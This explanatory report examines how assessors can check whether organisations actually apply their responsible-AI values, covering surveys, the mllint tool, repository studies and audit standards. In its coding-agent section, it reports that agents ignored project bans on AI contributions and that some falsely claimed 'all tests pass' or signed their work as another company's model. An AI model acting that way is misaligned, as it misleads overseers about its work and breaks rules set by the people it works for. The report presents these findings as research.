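# Showing that a team holds and applies its responsible-AI values when code cannot prove it

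## Responsible-AI values and what it means to check them

Responsible-AI values are the ethical commitments that an organisation says guide how it builds and uses artificial intelligence, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Companies and public bodies publish them as principles, policies or codes of conduct. Checking them means finding out whether the people doing the work share the values, whether the values change what the team builds, and whether the people affected fare any better. Source code contains little evidence of this because it determines what a program does but rarely records why its makers chose that behaviour.

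SE-ML's *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning*, a catalogue from a Dutch research project on machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data), sorts some 45 practices into six groups: data, training, coding, deployment, team and governance. Practice 39, in the governance group, is "Establish Responsible AI Values".

SE-ML's *Establish Responsible AI Values* briefly describes the practice in two steps. First, a team subscribes to a code of conduct or writes its own, perhaps starting from the principles of Google or Microsoft or from the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. It then refines the code into governance objectives that fit its application. The choice of objectives depends on the data, the use and the organisation. For example, a team that processes personal information needs privacy objectives, a team working on self-driving cars needs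 safety objectives, and a government agency may have to use open data and non-proprietary algorithms.

SE-ML also claims that a code of conduct builds trust with users and "enhances the auditability" of the development process and its products. The auditability claim is half right, because an auditor needs both a standard and evidence, and a code supplies only the standard. If a hospital team writes "we protect patient privacy", an auditor knows what to ask about but has no evidence to examine. The refined objectives help more, because an auditor can catch a team breaking a rule such as "no patient record leaves the hospital's servers". The researchers' own classification is consistent with this limited role for a code. In *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) matched each of their practices to one of the European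 expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They put establishing values under transparency, and audit trails and third-party audits under accountability.

### How many teams had adopted the practice

The survey data are sparse and dated. The project's first survey, *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), collected 313 valid responses on 29 practices, before the catalogue had an entry on values. Serban and colleagues added that entry in 2021, along with 13 others drawn from academic papers and industry writing, and extended the questionnaire to cover them. They received 103 answers in three months, of which 42 remained after they removed respondents who were not on a team using machine learning or had left too many questions blank.

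Respondents rated their team's adoption of each practice on a four-step scale from "not at all" to "completely". Adoption of the new practices was low overall, and lowest for securing the application against attack. Establishing values was among the better adopted. Serban and colleagues guessed that it was more feasible than the rest, which is sensible, since a team can sign a code of conduct in an afternoon, while testing a model for bias takes data, time and expertise. Respondents also graded themselves, so "completely" may have meant that the values governed every release, or only that a document existed. The researchers said more objective, evidence-based measurement was still needed.

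Later work on the same survey did not fill the gap. *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams* (Deve, 2024) analysed 139 teams but kept only the questions common to both versions of the questionnaire, which excluded the one on values. The most similar practice it covered was "Enforce fairness and privacy", which 54 teams said they had mostly or completely adopted, compared with 102 for expressing their training objective in a clear metric. SE-ML dates its collection of practices to around 2021, so all of these numbers describe the early 2020s.

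These sources disagree slightly about how hard the practice is. SE-ML rates it "advanced". Deve, who had no adoption data for it and reasoned from its content, put it at the lowest level of governance, as something the other governance practices build on. Both ratings make sense if "establishing" a value can mean either writing it down or making sure the team follows it.

### Stated, believed, acted on, effective

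At least four questions hide in that one verb, and people who assess organisations often run them together:

- Stated: does the organisation say that it holds the value?
- Believed: do the people who work there think it matters?
- Acted on: does it change what they do?
- Effective: does acting on it improve the result for the people it is supposed to protect?

It is easy to check whether an organisation has stated a value, because there is either a document or there isn't. It is harder to check whether the organisation believes in it, because an organisation has no mind and its people differ. The engineers may care about privacy while the executive who sets the deadlines does not. How strongly people believe also matters. Serban and Visser's *Why do ML engineers struggle to build trustworthy ML applications?* concluded that practitioners knew about the ethical risks of badly built systems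 but were preoccupied with older problems, such as getting a system to cope with more users. When asked to rank what drove their design decisions, practitioners put security, privacy and robustness below performance and scalability. A survey that asks only for agreement will overstate belief, because someone can agree that privacy matters and still rank it well down the list.

A team shows its values most clearly when acting on them means giving up something else it wants. If the fairest model is also the most accurate, choosing it doesn't show that the team values fairness. Serban and colleagues list more revealing decisions: whether to accept a less accurate model because it is less biased, whether to prefer one that people can interpret, and whether to use machine learning at all. Researchers keep finding that teams struggle to act on their beliefs. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is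 currently hodgepodge*, describe gaps in how practitioners become aware of responsible-AI practices, deliberate over them and carry them out. A scoping review, *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024), goes further and concludes that the guidelines currently "fail to impact practice". Its reasons include that the guidelines are abstract, that conflicting values are hard to choose between, and that nobody inside the organisation argues for the guidelines and answers for them. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists lack of power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers. A junior engineer who holds these values but has no say over the release date will therefore leave much the same evidence as one who doesn't hold them.

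Measuring effectiveness requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and few teams have one. The 2024 review also lists the difficulty of measuring success among its reasons. A team also can't simply borrow a method that worked elsewhere. SE-ML's *Insights into Recent Engineering Practices for Machine Learning*, a follow-up review of papers from 2022 to 2025, found that responsible AI was the most common theme among new engineering practices, but that how well a fairness practice works depends heavily on where a team applies it.

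In an invented example, a bank's team builds a model that scores loan applications. The bank's website promises fair treatment to applicants of every age. In separate interviews, all six engineers can explain how the model might disadvantage young applicants, and this bothers them. Their release procedure requires them to compare the scores of young and old borrowers who repaid their loans. They did so before two of the last four releases but skipped it before the other two, when a deadline was close. The comparison also leaves out reliable young applicants the bank rejected, because the bank only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them. The bank still rejects these applicants at the same rate. The team passes on stating the value and believing in it, has a mixed record on acting on it, and fails on effect.

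A rival bank might publish nothing and employ engineers who find the subject tedious, yet still run a sound test before every release because its lawyers insist. Its applicants are better off. The engineers' belief in the values is more or less irrelevant in situations the procedure covers, but it matters in cases nobody wrote a procedure for and once the lawyers stop insisting. Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" for a split between policy and daily work, or between daily work and its intended result.

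### Who wants the answer, and why a published statement is weak evidence

People need to know different things about a team's responsible-AI values. A manager about to approve a release needs to know whether the team ran its checks and whether those checks can detect problems. A customer who buys the scoring model is also harmed if it is unfair, but often sees only the contract and whatever documents the seller provides. A regulator usually looks first at conduct, because most legal duties apply to engineers whether or not they care about the values. Staff want to know whether a colleague who objects will be heard or will be given a bad appraisal.

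Investors have been the most visible group asking companies about their responsible-AI values. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports on a coalition of investors that has pressed companies about ethical AI since 2022. Of 76 companies, 52 responded in some way, though the quality of the responses varied widely. More companies disclosed ethical principles as the coalition contacted them, which suggests that the pressure worked, at least in producing more statements. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) argues that investors should instead want evidence of how a company approves, monitors, corrects and, when necessary, withdraws its models.

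A statement of values is weak evidence partly because a firm that doesn't hold the values can easily publish one. Suppose that 95 in 100 firms that let fairness guide their decisions publish a fairness principle, and that 90 in 100 firms that ignore fairness do too. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a firm is committed to fairness should become only about 51% confident after finding its published principle. Now suppose the reader finds a dated record of a release that the firm held back over a fairness problem, and that such records exist at 60 in 100 of the committed firms and 10 in 100 of the others. The reader's confidence should rise to about 86%. These numbers are made up, but in general, evidence that a firm holds a value is stronger the harder it would be for a firm without that value to produce it.

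Statements are also general. "Fairness" in lending could mean approving young and old applicants at equal rates, or wrongly refusing them at equal rates, and a bank can do one without the other. An analysis of 1,000 companies, published by Thomson Reuters, found that 71% of those with an AI strategy included principles based on notions such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy". Because these words are so common, they do little to distinguish one company from another.

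The party being judged writes the statement and chooses what to mention, and disclosure figures suggest which subjects companies find comfortable. In the larger dataset of 2,972 companies that Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO assembled from public sources, 43.7% say publicly that they have an AI strategy and 40% report oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% report no assessment of AI's impact of any kind. The World Benchmarking Alliance found a similar drop in 2024: 71 of the companies it follows had ethical AI principles, and 29 disclosed how they put them into practice, up from 8 a year earlier. The gap therefore seems to be closing, at least in what companies publish. Some companies surely do more than they disclose, especially small firms where nobody has time to write it up, so the absence of a disclosure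 is also weak evidence.

None of this makes the statement useless. It gives staff something to quote in an argument and outsiders something to hold the organisation to.

### Terms for the evidence

Anyone who wants more than the values statement has to look at what the organisation does and the evidence this leaves. The report uses the terms below throughout and illustrates them with examples from the invented bank.

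| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering artefact | Anything a team produces in building software: code, tests, configuration files, logs, trained models | An engineer writes a script that compares scores across age groups. |
| Control | A defined step whose purpose is to make a commitment hold in practice | The team must run the script before every release. |
| Process record | A dated trace of how a decision came about: who raised what, who decided, on what grounds | A note of 3 March shows that an engineer reported a gap in scores and that the head of lending postponed the release because of it. |
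| Review gate | A point in development that a project may not pass until named reviewers have agreed | The release system stays locked until the head of lending and a compliance officer both approve. |
| Exception | A case in which someone skipped a control, carried it out late or overrode it | The team released two versions without running the script. |
| Ethics-based audit | A structured check of an organisation's conduct against ethical principles, often its own | An outside firm picks ten past releases and compares each with the bank's fairness policy. |
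| Assurance | The degree of justified confidence that an examination gives to people who rely on it | A regulator can rely more on the audit if the outside firm chose the ten releases than if the bank did. |

Some of these overlap. A review gate is a control that can stop a project, and an automatic log can serve as a process record if it shows who decided and why. An exception need not count against a team. A team that records and explains its exceptions gives a reviewer better evidence than one whose files show none, because an empty file may only mean that nobody was keeping track.

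The terms also differ in where a reviewer has to look. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), another collection of recommended practices, divides them into patterns for governance, for the development process and for the product itself. Product patterns are the most likely to leave artefacts in a repository, the versioned store of a project's code and related files. A static-analysis tool such as mllint, which inspects a project's files without running the program, can at least look for them there. The bank's repository would contain the script, but probably not the argument that led the head of lending to postpone the release.

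## Checking the code first: what a repository can and cannot show

An assessor will usually open the repository first, which is sensible because it is easy to search and engineers wrote most of it to make software work rather than to impress an assessor. But the repository rarely records why the team made its choices.

### The mllint study

Researchers who were trying to automate the checking stated this limit plainly. *Project smells* (van Oort, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), from Delft University of Technology and the bank ING, presented mllint, a free static-analysis tool for Python machine-learning projects. On the project page, van Oort explains that the tool began as part of a master's thesis and aims to recommend only practices that the public can verify.

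Programmers already used static analysis to find "code smells", patterns such as duplicated code that often signal trouble. In earlier work, van Oort and others had found that developers struggled to keep track of outside software libraries in nearly half of the open-source machine-learning projects in their sample. That is a fault in how people run a project, and it cannot be seen in any single line of code. The researchers named such faults "project smells" and built mllint to look for them in five areas: version control, dependency management, code quality, testing and continuous integration (a service that rebuilds and tests software automatically after each change). The tool scores a project from 0 to 100% on each rule and suggests improvements.

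To decide which rules to write, they went through the SE-ML catalogue and a similar list from Google. For each practice, they asked how a program could detect it in a project's source code and how reliable the result would be. They recorded their estimates on a five-colour scale. Red meant that a tool could not measure the practice, yellow that it could, but probably unreliably, and green that it could do so reliably and accurately.

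They gave an example of each. Checking that input data is complete, balanced and well distributed was green, because they expected the data to be available through the repository and a few statistical tests to be enough. Continuous integration was yellow, because a program can easily detect a project's configuration file for it but can't easily determine whether the jobs in that file are right for the project. "Establish Responsible AI Values" was red, because they saw it as a value of the team or organisation that nobody could deduce from the repository. They also said that a tool like theirs could not enforce risk assessment.

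They then tried mllint on eight projects at ING, and the results suggest that the green and yellow ratings were optimistic. They left continuous integration, a yellow practice, out of their findings because the check had a false positive, even though it covered only the easy half of the practice. The green rating was a prediction, since the tool had no rule for data quality yet and the researchers listed one as future work. It was probably a poor prediction for a bank's projects, because most of the data wasn't in the repository. Engineers at ING usually pulled it from a separate storage system or downloaded it from an internal sharing service.

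The trial also showed that an assessor can easily misread a low score. mllint checked for one particular tool for keeping versions of data. None of the eight projects used it, but some engineers had another arrangement that they considered good enough. A missing control may also only mean that the project is at an early stage. Both production-ready projects had automated tests that passed, while three of the others had no tests. The 22 mllint users who answered a survey, 14 of them at ING, considered most of the checks more important for a finished product than for a proof of concept.

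Others later used mllint to count smells on a larger scale. Hauser, in another master's thesis, ran it on open-source projects to see whether the choice of machine-learning library was associated with particular smells. This is a reasonable use of the tool, and it does not cover the red practices.

### The same code fits different motives

Van Oort and colleagues justified the red rating in one sentence. I think the rating rests on several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

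Suppose the bank's repository contains the script that compares scores across age groups. An engineer would write such a script if she worried about young applicants, if lawyers demanded it, or if she was trying out a new library. The code could be identical in each case, so it can't establish which values she holds. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several theories equally well.

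In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for measuring or reducing bias. They found 1,885 candidates and kept 204, excluding, among others, projects that imported a library without using it or mentioned it only in a comment. Of the 204, 70.59% used the libraries for learning and exploration, such as in tutorials, and 29.4% applied them to real problems such as credit approval. The share of practical projects may be somewhat higher, because the researchers excluded those with only one contributor. One project that passed the filter called a fairness library only for a data-preparation function, which the researchers said had no bearing on fairness.

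The researchers could tell from the calls to the library only that somebody was measuring bias. To find out what each project was for, two of them read its name, description and documentation, and in unclear cases its source files. This took about 25 hours.

Counting function calls is also a poor way to find out which values developers care about most. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that used at least one of 20 responsible-AI libraries. They extracted 5,733 function calls (places where a program uses a library) and sorted them by principle. They also sorted a sample of issues (posted bug reports and requests) from a larger set of machine-learning projects, and surveyed contributors to the 85 projects.

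| Measure | Privacy | Transparency and explainability | Fairness | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 5,120 (89.3%) | 439 (7.7%) | 118 (2.1%) | 55 (1.0%) |
| Projects using such a library | 26 | 47 | 14 | 3 |
| Issues that raised the principle, out of 382 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Survey responses naming the principle | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Privacy ranks first by number of calls, transparency by number of projects and issues, and security in the survey. The privacy projects averaged nearly 200 calls each, and the fairness projects about 8. Part of that difference probably comes from how the libraries work, since a program may have to call an encryption function at every step but can measure a gap between groups once, at the end. Accountability is missing from the table because none of the libraries had explicit features for it. The researchers chose projects that used these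 libraries, so their figures can't show how common such code is in machine learning generally.

Only 22 of the 2,735 people contacted for the survey responded. Four of the 22 were not familiar with the concept of responsible AI, although they had contributed to projects that the researchers selected as examples of it. They may have worked on other parts of the code, but an assessor who inferred their beliefs from the repository would still have been wrong.

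The argument from motives therefore strongly supports claims about what a team believes, but gives much weaker support to claims about what it does, as in the case of the rival bank whose lawyers insisted on a test.

### Decisions that leave little or no code

Some of the best evidence of a team's values is software that it refused to build. If the bank's engineers reject a proposal to predict divorces from card payments because they find it intrusive, and they do so before anyone starts programming, there is no repository to inspect. A less scrupulous bank that never thought of the idea would have no repository either, so the absence of code cannot distinguish between the two.

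A reviewer can often recover the code for an abandoned feature because Git, the version-control system that all eight ING projects used, keeps earlier versions of files. The recovered code usually doesn't show why the team deleted it. The feature may have been unfair or too slow, or the only person who understood it may have left. Developers can also discard a whole line of work before it reaches the shared repository. The claim that abandoned work leaves no code is therefore too strong, but the code that remains rarely proves anything about the team's values.

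Outsiders also see only the repositories that an organisation lets them see. Van Oort and colleagues could not get access to ING's more sensitive projects because of internal rules about the data or function involved. Lapses in those projects would presumably do the most harm.

A repository may also not show why a team made a trade-off. If the bank's team accepts a less accurate model because it treats young applicants better, the repository may contain only the chosen model and a changed setting. Even if it contains both models and their test results, the people in the meeting know the reason for the choice, but a reader of the repository can't rule out that the team picked the less accurate model because it was cheaper to run.

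Such discussions sometimes leave a written trace. Foalem and colleagues found that 31 of the 382 issues they sampled, or 8.1%, touched on a responsible-AI principle. But contributors to open-source projects often live far apart and have to argue in writing, whereas a bank's team can settle the matter in person. The hosting site also normally stores issues separately from the repository's files, so an assessor who receives only a copy of the files won't see them.

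Logs, the records a program writes as it runs, were even less informative. In a sample of 340 logging statements from the 85 projects, the researchers found hyperparameters (the settings that control training), model weights and measures of performance such as accuracy. Nearly three quarters of the statements recorded no metric, and the researchers concluded that practitioners do not log metrics for responsible AI. However, one credit-risk project saved its fairness results in a separate spreadsheet file, so a search of the logs alone can miss work a team has done.

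This argument depends more on what teams usually keep in repositories than on what repositories can hold. A team could store its meeting minutes next to its code, but an assessor who relied on them would still have to judge them as a process record.

### Values that nobody follows

A team can also state its values in a repository's written documentation. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets, teams usually do this in the "card" that describes each project. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million cards for references to the European Union's AI Act. They found relevant references in 1,394 cards, or about 1 in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 contained a claim about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long.

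The claims were mostly about who was responsible for compliance and seldom about how anyone had achieved it, which, the researchers point out, makes it hard to tell whether the projects comply. Some owners passed the responsibility to whoever used their model. Another wrote that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply, citing a threshold of computing power that appears in non-binding guidance but not in the Act's definition. A written claim can be sincere and still be mistaken. The absence of claims on the other cards is also weak evidence, because many owners may handle legal questions elsewhere.

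Newer files that give instructions to coding agents look more promising. These agents are language models that write and change code with some independence, and developers often leave instructions for them in a repository file called AGENTS.md. A value written there is at least supposed to change what the agent does. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 repositories in a preliminary study in May 2026 and picked out six examples. In one, a developer told the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", and the researchers could not say what an agent should do differently. In another, the instructions listed names from different ethnic backgrounds and told the agent to look for different outcomes for people with the same qualifications, and an assessor can find out whether anyone ran that test.

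A much larger study, *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. The researchers collected 40,079 configuration files for coding agents from 8,893 GitHub repositories. They used two language models to look for statements matching any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and counted a file if either model flagged it. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

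The researchers compared the classifier's results with human judgements, weighting them to match the whole collection. Precision was 0.85 and recall 0.89, so about 15 in 100 flagged files contained nothing relevant, and the classifier missed about 11 in 100 relevant files. These errors largely cancel out, and if the rates hold throughout, the true share of relevant files is about 38%. The classifier was less dependable at identifying which principle a statement belonged to. On a combined score of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.96 for accountability but only 0.68 for human-centred values.

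A bigger problem with the headline figure is that the instructions counted under a principle were often narrower than its name suggests. Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files. The researchers read 95 of these closely and found that 57 required the agent to get a person's approval before acting, for instance before deleting something. Only 15 asked a person to review the finished work. Fairness appeared in 5.6% of files. In the 93 that the researchers read, the instructions concerned translating text, making software usable for people with disabilities, and writing for readers who aren't experts, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. The list of names in the earlier study shows that such instructions exist, but they must be rare. By this count, a bank that told its agent to translate every button in its app would be counted as addressing fairness,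 even if its loan model rejected reliable young applicants.

Gao and colleagues matched the content of instructions to principles. They do not claim that ethics was the reason for the instructions, and they acknowledge that some matches may simply be good engineering. A developer who tells an agent to ask before deleting files may just not want to lose the files. Gao and colleagues also did not test whether agents obey the instructions.

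A few months earlier, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) had tested whether coding agents obey the rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, they gave four agents real bugs to fix in copies of 49 repositories. Depending on the project, the rules banned AI contributions, required the agent to disclose its involvement, required it to run certain checks, or reserved a step for a human. When the agent's software did not automatically load the file containing the rules, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

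Placing a rule where the agent would see it helped with some rules but hardly at all with others. When the researchers copied the disclosure rule into a file that loads automatically, three of the four agents disclosed their involvement more often, in 60% to 77% of runs. Some disclosures were false, because an agent signed its work as another company's model. Without help, no agent respected a ban in any of 118 runs. When the researchers quoted the ban to them, one agent declined in 3 of 30 runs and the others never did. Newer models may well behave better, but an assessor would have to test them to find out, because the instruction file is the same either way.

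Of the arguments for the red rating, this one has the most direct evidence behind it.

### Whether a language model could read the values out of the code

One could object that all this reflects the crude tools of 2022. mllint recognised particular files and tools, while a language model can now read an entire repository, including its comments, tests and the messages developers attach to each change.

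The objection is a good one for the yellow practices, because a language model can move them towards green. It can read the jobs in a continuous-integration file and compare them with what the project does. It might find that the bank has a fairness script but no job runs it, or that a job runs it and then ignores the result. It might also detect a home-made data-versioning system where mllint would have reported nothing.

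The assessor would still have to check the model's reading against human judgement. Gao and colleagues first prompted their two models with only the definitions of the principles, and the models found 35% of the relevant files, by the researchers' weighted estimate. The figure rose to 90% after they added examples of borderline cases that human annotators had worked through.

Better reading doesn't help with the red practices, because the information is missing. If the head of lending at one bank postpones a release because of the gap in scores, and the same release slips at another bank because a colleague is ill, the two repositories could be identical when nobody writes down the reason. Even a skilled reader would then have to give the same answer for both, and would be wrong about at least one. A language model asked for the reason may well produce a plausible one, which is worse than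 no answer if the assessor treats it as a finding.

A language model agent can also write a thoughtful ethics section for a repository in seconds, even if the team has never discussed the subject. Yang and colleagues found agents reporting that "all tests pass" when the command log contained no matching test. They trusted the log over the claim, and an assessor should do the same.

If people wrote their reasons down, a language model can find them far faster than a person could. How useful this is depends on what the team chose to record.

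### What code does prove

None of this makes the repository a waste of time. For narrow claims about what software does, it is often the best evidence available, provided that the assessor separates claims that sound alike. In the bank's case they might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The fairness test exists | The script is in the version of the code that the bank released | Nobody runs it |
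| The test ran | The build system's log gives the version, the date and the result | It ran on old data or on a different model |
| A failure blocks the release | The release settings require a pass, and a trial failure does stop a release | An administrator can switch the requirement off |
| Every release passed | Each release matches a logged pass | The pass mark is too lenient |

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it, and the later ones need evidence from outside the repository. The build system usually keeps the logs, and the hosting site may hold the settings that decide who can override a failed test. A check can easily stop too early. For example, mllint can report how many tests passed, but it takes that number from a report of an earlier run and does not run the tests.

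A test that blocks a release is much better evidence than a written instruction, because it works whether or not the engineer or the agent agrees with it. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that a project serious about banning AI contributions has to enforce the ban outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the change. Few developers seem to do this for ethics. In Gao and colleagues' collection, the file types that can restrict an agent directly or connect it to other tools made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements. The true share may be higher, since a classifier that looks for statements can miss a rule written as a command.

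Code can prove more once somebody has turned a vague standard into a number. In *Governance-as-Code* (2026), Paul and Nandy do this for parts of the AI Act that use phrases such as "appropriate levels". They define 43 criteria that a machine can check, run the checks automatically as developers build and release the software, and produce evidence sorted by article of the Act. To test for one form of bias, they vary the demographic details in a request and measure whether the system's answers change. A log from such a system can prove that a release met the declared threshold, but it can't prove that the threshold was right. If the bank allows a gap of five points between young and old borrowers, the code contains that limit but not the reasons somebody found it acceptable.

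Code is often stronger evidence against a team than for it. If the bank promises never to use an applicant's age, and the released program feeds age into the model, the assessor has found a broken promise without interviewing anyone. A program that never mentions age is weaker evidence that the bank kept its promise, because it may still use something closely related to age, such as how long the applicant has held an account.

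The history of the files can be as revealing as their contents. An assessor can see whether the fairness script has been there for two years or was added the week before the audit. Developers can alter the dates that Git records, so the hosting site's own logs are safer to rely on. If someone raised the permitted gap from three points to eight on the evening before a release, the assessor still won't know why, but can ask that person about the change.

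## Turning a stated value into claims that can be checked

Whether raising the permitted gap broke a promise depends on what the team had promised. "We value fairness" is too vague to decide this, because a team can say it with a limit of three points, eight points or no limit. Someone has to turn the value into claims that evidence could contradict. The organisation can do this when it writes its commitments. If it doesn't, the assessor has to, and the organisation can then object that the assessor's claims are not what it meant.

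### Verifiable claims

By April 2020, many companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report published that month by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Verifying a claim in this sense does not require mathematical proof, as it does in some branches of computing.

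Brundage and colleagues thought vagueness was perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking what AI developers said. Their six examples of developers' claims range from fairly precise to hopelessly broad. If a company promises to follow the data-usage protocols it has specified, an assessor can compare those protocols with its access logs. A promise not to sell systems "intended to cause harm" is about the company's intentions, which are as hard to infer from its products as from its code. The last example is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is so broad that it is hard to imagine a company admitting it had broken it.

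This way of laying out a case comes from safety engineering, where nuclear and aviation firms use it. The team writes down the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them separately. People tend to leave out the argument. A test log from March may be genuine evidence, but somebody still has to explain why a test on last year's job applicants shows how a model treats this year's.

The report's hardware and software proposals date from 2020, but researchers who study ethics-based audits still use its definition. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified at all. "Our engineers care about fairness" may be one of them, though it could still be true.

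### From a value to a test in six steps

The examples from here on come from a hypothetical company that sells software for hiring and managing staff. Last year it released 120 AI features, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. It lists fairness among its values and has made one commitment under that heading: no AI feature ships before a fairness review. All 120 features fall within the commitment. The company, or an assessor, could get from the value to a test like this:

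1. Value. Write down whom the value protects and from what. Here, applicants and employees should not do worse because of their age, sex, ethnicity or disability.
2. Commitment. State what the company will or won't do, and define the words that people could later argue about. An "AI feature" is any function whose output comes from a trained model. It "ships" when the first customer can use it, including in a trial.
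3. Control. Say who does what. Here, a reviewer from outside the feature's team compares its results across groups and approves or refuses it in writing.
4. Expected trace. Work out what would exist if people had followed the control. There should be a dated approval for each feature that names the reviewer and the version reviewed.
5. Test. Take the list of releases from the system that delivers software to customers, and look for an approval for each one.
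6. Failure. Decide which finding would count against the company. Here it is any feature that shipped without an approval, before its approval, or in a materially different version from the one approved.

The test in step 5 has to start from the releases, because an assessor who starts from the review team's files will miss any feature that skipped review.

The company has to define what counts as failure before anyone looks at the records. Suppose the assessor finds that a feature reached five customers two days before its approval, and a manager says it was only a "soft launch". If the company had already defined shipping to include trials, the feature shipped early. Otherwise, they could argue for weeks about whether a soft launch counts as shipping, and the company would probably win.

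In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) extended a similar German model from 2020. That model goes from values to criteria, then to indicators, which are questions, and finally to "observables", which are graded answers. Under transparency, for example, one criterion is documentation of how the system operates, and one indicator is whether anyone has documented the system's characteristics. They added principles between values and criteria, and tried the result on a robot that scouts for radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program. They concluded that the model must be adapted to each new use, which is also true of the six steps. Grades can give more detail than a pass or a fail, but someone still has to decide which grade is too low.

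### Existing, well designed, followed and effective

"We have a fairness review" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The review exists | Ask for the procedure, the reviewers' names and a completed review | Nobody can produce a completed review |
| It is well designed | Give the reviewers a feature with a known bias, and check that they have the power to refuse it | They approve it, or their refusal would not stop the release |
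| The company followed it all year | Compare release and approval dates for the 120 features | A feature shipped before its approval |
| It had an effect | Compare the versions that teams submitted with the versions that customers received | Harmful gaps between groups are as large as before |

Auditors of company accounts already assess a control's design separately from its operation. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, a control is well designed if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which the US standards institute wrote for security and privacy, also requires assessors to determine whether controls produce the desired outcome.

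A company can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If each review takes three minutes and consists of a signature, the company could follow the procedure for all 120 features without protecting anyone. If the reviews are excellent but began in July, the control is well designed but the company's claim about the full year is false. Under the PCAOB standard, tests that cover a longer period therefore provide stronger evidence.

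The standard also ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, so the head of product cannot establish any of the four claims by saying that everything goes through review. But according to the standard, some things, such as management's "philosophy and operating style", may leave no documents, and auditors may then have to combine questions with observation. Much of what people mean by a team's values may likewise leave no documents.

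One early release among the 120 would make the company's commitment false, because the company said "no AI feature". The control would still have worked in 119 of 120 cases (99.2%), and an auditor following *AS 2201* could call it effective, because the standard doesn't require a control to operate without any deviation. An assessor should report both findings. If the company thinks one or two exceptions a year are acceptable, it should say so in the commitment before the year begins.

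The claim about effect is the hardest to test, partly because the company rightly put every feature in scope for review, which leaves no unreviewed features for comparison. Features from the year before could serve if the company was not yet reviewing them, but its data or engineers may have changed since then. Comparing submitted and released versions avoids this problem but has a smaller one. Engineers who expect a strict review may fix a bias before they submit, so the comparison would miss some of the review's benefit.

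### Wording that makes failure impossible

All of this depends on the company having written a commitment it could break. Small changes of wording would have spared it the risk:

| Commitment | What would break it |
|---|---|
| No AI feature ships before a fairness review | One unreviewed release out of 120 |
| High-risk AI features receive a fairness review before release | Nothing, if the company labels no feature high-risk |
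| Our AI features receive a fairness review | Nothing yet, since the company can always say that the review is still to come |
| We consider fairness throughout development | Nothing |

The last version sounds the most ambitious because it covers all of development, but the company could publish it whether it had reviewed all 120 features or none.

ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, publishes guidance on the criteria an assurance provider needs before it can give an opinion on something other than financial statements. The criteria can come from an internal code of conduct, but not from a vague description of expectations. When a law or regulation looks too vague, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. If they could, the organisation has to write down how it interprets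 the rule, and the assessor uses that interpretation alongside the rule itself. Criteria that are too vague for a thorough examination are also too vague for a less demanding one.

Even high-profile commitments are often vague. Sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House first announced in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. They broke the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

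The researchers took the wording of each indicator from the commitments, which kept the indicators faithful to the text but preserved some of its vagueness. One indicator, for example, is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The scorers had to work out more specific criteria as they went along, and they disagreed with one another. The researchers accept that yes/no indicators are "potentially reductive", and that a zero may only mean that the company published nothing. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A company may well have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects them, and some of the signatories mostly don't build models.

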